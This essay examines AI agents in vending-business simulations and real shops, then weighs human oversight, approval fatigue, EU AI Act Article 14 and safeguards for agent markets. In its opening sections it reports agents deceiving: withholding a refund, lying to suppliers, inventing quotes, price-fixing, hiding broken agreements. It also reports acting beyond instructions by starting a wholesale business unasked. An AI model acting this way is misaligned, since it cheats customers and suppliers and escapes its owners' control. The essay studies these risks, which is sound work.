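In Andon Labs' test, Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it. Its review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World, a fan site that quotes Andon Labs' report. It got a 40% price cut from one supplier after telling them it bought over 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it was also buying elsewhere. In the competitive version of the test, it persuaded all three rivals to fix prices, and the price of a bottle of water rose to $3, according to Futurism. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers.

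Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model behaved much better but had a lower balance. The next model, Fable 5, behaved worse again. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the agent invented a lower quote from a competing distributor and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. In another Andon Labs business simulation, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

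In July, Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed, a Japanese summary of TechCrunch's article, reported that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 dropped its agreement with Kimi but didn't tell Kimi for a week, while both rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

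These agents agreed on prices by email, whereas the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Investigators and the company that owns the agent could both read such emails, and the company would find it hard to argue that no agreement existed.

### How much a simulation can show

The simulation scores an agent only on money, so cheating a customer or supplier doesn't lower its score unless that person then trades with it less. Real shops also face lawsuits, bad reviews and inspectors. The test therefore shows what an agent might do for a firm that expects almost no penalty for cheating.

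It is less clear whether the agents would behave the same way in a real shop. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and people can bluff in board games without cheating their customers. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has established whether models distinguish tests from real business as reliably as people distinguish games from life. Five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic's audits and a year of competition for money are very different situations.

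Project Vend is the only direct comparison with a real shop, and its agents made the opposite mistake by giving too much away. But they ran on older models and dealt with real customers who pressed them for discounts. The simulation shows that a commercial language model may fix prices or mislead a supplier when its instructions stress profit, but not how often this would happen in real trade.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than the other models with the same kind of objective, so the objective alone can't explain their conduct, and developers can change that conduct through training. But a shop owner who chose a model by its balance would have picked Opus 5 over Opus 4.8. Misconduct doesn't always raise profits, though, as Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, notes that Fable 5 underperformed although it formed cartels in most runs.

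### Who approves what

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and staff helped with orders and restocking if an agent asked.

| Decision | Project Vend, second phase | Andon Labs' office machines | Vending-Bench |
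|---|---|---|---|
| What to stock | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Prices | Agent, above a minimum margin set by the AI manager | Agent | Agent |
| Paying suppliers | Person checks first | Agent, with staff help on request | Agent |
| Lenient treatment of customers | AI manager | Agent | Agent |
| Restocking | People | People | Simulated |

Andon Labs has since given other agents real money to run physical businesses. Distill Intelligence reports that one of them, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, closed business deals and hosted events, including one that lost money in exchange for publicity. The report gives no profit figure and no account of what Mona's human colleagues had to approve.

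In Project Vend, a human checked payments leaving the business. This protects the owner from bad purchases, but the person who approves payments would never see the agent withhold a refund, make a false claim to a supplier or email a rival about prices, because none of these involves a payment. All the worst conduct in Vending-Bench would pass this check. Preventing it would take a different safeguard, such as a block on messages to competitors or a rule that the software pays small refunds automatically. These limits would cost the owner some profit if the agent could otherwise get away with cheating.

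A person could also read everything the agent writes. A Vending-Bench run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 for each simulated day. At one minute per message, reading them would take about 8 to 16 minutes a day for one machine. For a chain of 100 machines, it would take 14 to 27 hours a day, and the owner would have to hire several people to do it full-time.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

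Those readers might also get worse at the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that current designs for AI agents weaken the skills on which oversight depends. An agent produces plans, messages and reports faster than its user can study them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. The user starts to approve without reading, which the paper calls approval fatigue. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories, where better automation gave operators less practice and so left them less prepared when it failed.

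The paper's evidence comes from other people's studies. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found weaker critical thinking and loss of skill after long use of automated tools. One found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these studies followed people overseeing a business over months. The essay writers were using a model, not overseeing one, so that result may not apply to oversight.

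Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not test it. It would make a high approval rate look like success. RealPage similarly counted how often landlords accepted the rents it recommended.

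Some proposed remedies change how each decision is reviewed. The reviewer can write down a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, to avoid anchoring on it. The software can require an explicit check before a consequential step, present related actions together, or leave routine checks to a program. Other remedies change the reviewer's job by adding breaks, rotation, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. The reviewer should not benefit from what the agent proposes, and the employer should not reward the number of approvals. The first condition rules out the owner of a small shop, who is usually the only person watching the agent.

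Employers can also test reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output. If the owner of a chain hides 20 invented supplier quotes among real ones and the reviewer catches nine, the reviewer's detection rate for that kind of error is 45%. Few firms that rely on a reviewer know this rate. The paper warns that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may focus on scoring well in them once the results affect their pay. It cites separate evidence for several of the remedies, but no trial of all of them together with AI agents.

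### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will require some of these abilities for "high-risk" systems. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they operate. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind give little indication of whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

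Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas that the Act lists in an annex. Among profit-seeking uses, the list covers credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, recruitment, and software that decides on dismissals or assigns work according to people's behaviour. This last category should include much of what ride-hailing companies do. The list leaves out petrol prices, rents, personalised prices in shops, share trading, gambling bonuses and most advertising auctions. Article 14 therefore does not apply to them, though other European rules may, such as the limits on trading software.

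An agent that runs a shop therefore falls outside the Act's high-risk category in most cases, but it might enter that category if its work changes. Claudius, for example, tried to hire a security guard, and the Act treats software intended for recruitment as high-risk. Nobody had intended Claudius for recruitment, however, and it is unclear how a test based on intended use would apply to an agent that takes up a new task by itself.

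In June 2026 the EU's governments gave final approval to delaying the duties on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Nobody can yet measure what Article 14 achieves, and firms have at least an extra year to deploy agents without having to comply with it.

*Regulating AI Agents* judges the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The Act assumes that a system has clear limits when a firm deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the model's developer, the product's developer and the user have distinct responsibilities. An agent that plans its own steps and picks up new tools strains all three assumptions.

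If the owner has to approve every step, the agent no longer saves time. Approving only the important steps requires someone to know beforehand which those are. An off-switch is easier to provide, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. After using it, the owner would still have to pay for the agent's orders, honour its promises and perhaps explain a price agreement. A shop owner at least has more time to sort out the consequences than Knight Capital's staff had, because a shop's losses grow over days rather than seconds.

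### Rules for markets in which agents trade with each other

That will change if agents mostly deal with other agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect them to make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for a person to oversee in real time. The researchers, most of whom work at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, compare the risk with the American "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden fall in share prices. They conclude that safeguards must be in place beforehand.

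In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose safeguards for AI agents. The agents would trade in a partly closed market whose operator controls every channel to the outside world. People would check consequential actions, such as payments, before they took effect outside the market, but the researchers admit that the number of transactions could overwhelm the people checking them.

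Under the proposal, halts would start automatically when, for example, transactions between agents suddenly multiplied. The operator could first slow a few agents and, if that failed, pause all non-essential activity. Trading would resume only after someone had classified the problem. The proposal does not address the magnet effect, in which traders on an exchange may rush to trade before an expected halt.

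A tiny tax on each interaction between agents would discourage them from flooding the market. At one cent a message, a shop that sends 16 messages a day would pay 16 cents, and a program that sends a million would pay $10,000. The tax could also discourage useful haggling, and the researchers concede that it has drawbacks.

Every agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a verified legal owner. In the July run of Vending-Bench, the agents wrote to each other under pseudonyms. In a real market, an agent that could change its name would escape the consequences of a broken promise, and a cheated customer would have nobody to sue.

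Agents that have identities can also have reputations. An agent with a bad record would lose access to the market, and an agent taking on a risky task would first have to put down a deposit that it could lose. If the operator detects one fraud in ten, a $1,000 deposit deters only frauds worth less than $100. An independent AI overseer would judge whether the agent had behaved badly. Project Vend suggests that this overseer should run on a different model from the agents it judges.

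A reputation system could also help cartels last longer. Some of the agreements that Opus 5 broke fixed prices, and customers gain when a cartel's members cheat on one another. If rivals could look up who had broken such agreements, they would know whom to exclude. The system would therefore have to leave out unlawful promises, which the software can do only if it recognises them. The researchers propose searching transactions for signs of price fixing.

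Hardly any of this has been tried on agents that trade with real money. Stock exchanges use halts, but when Wang and Saxena simulated a market with 400 AI agents, the pause on trading in individual shares was never triggered. Some countries tax share trades. Identity registers, reputation scores and forfeitable deposits for AI agents are still proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves call for prototypes, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control. Vending-Bench would be a cheap place to start. Andon Labs could give the competing agents a shared record of broken promises in half of the runs and check whether they still charge $3 for a bottle of water.
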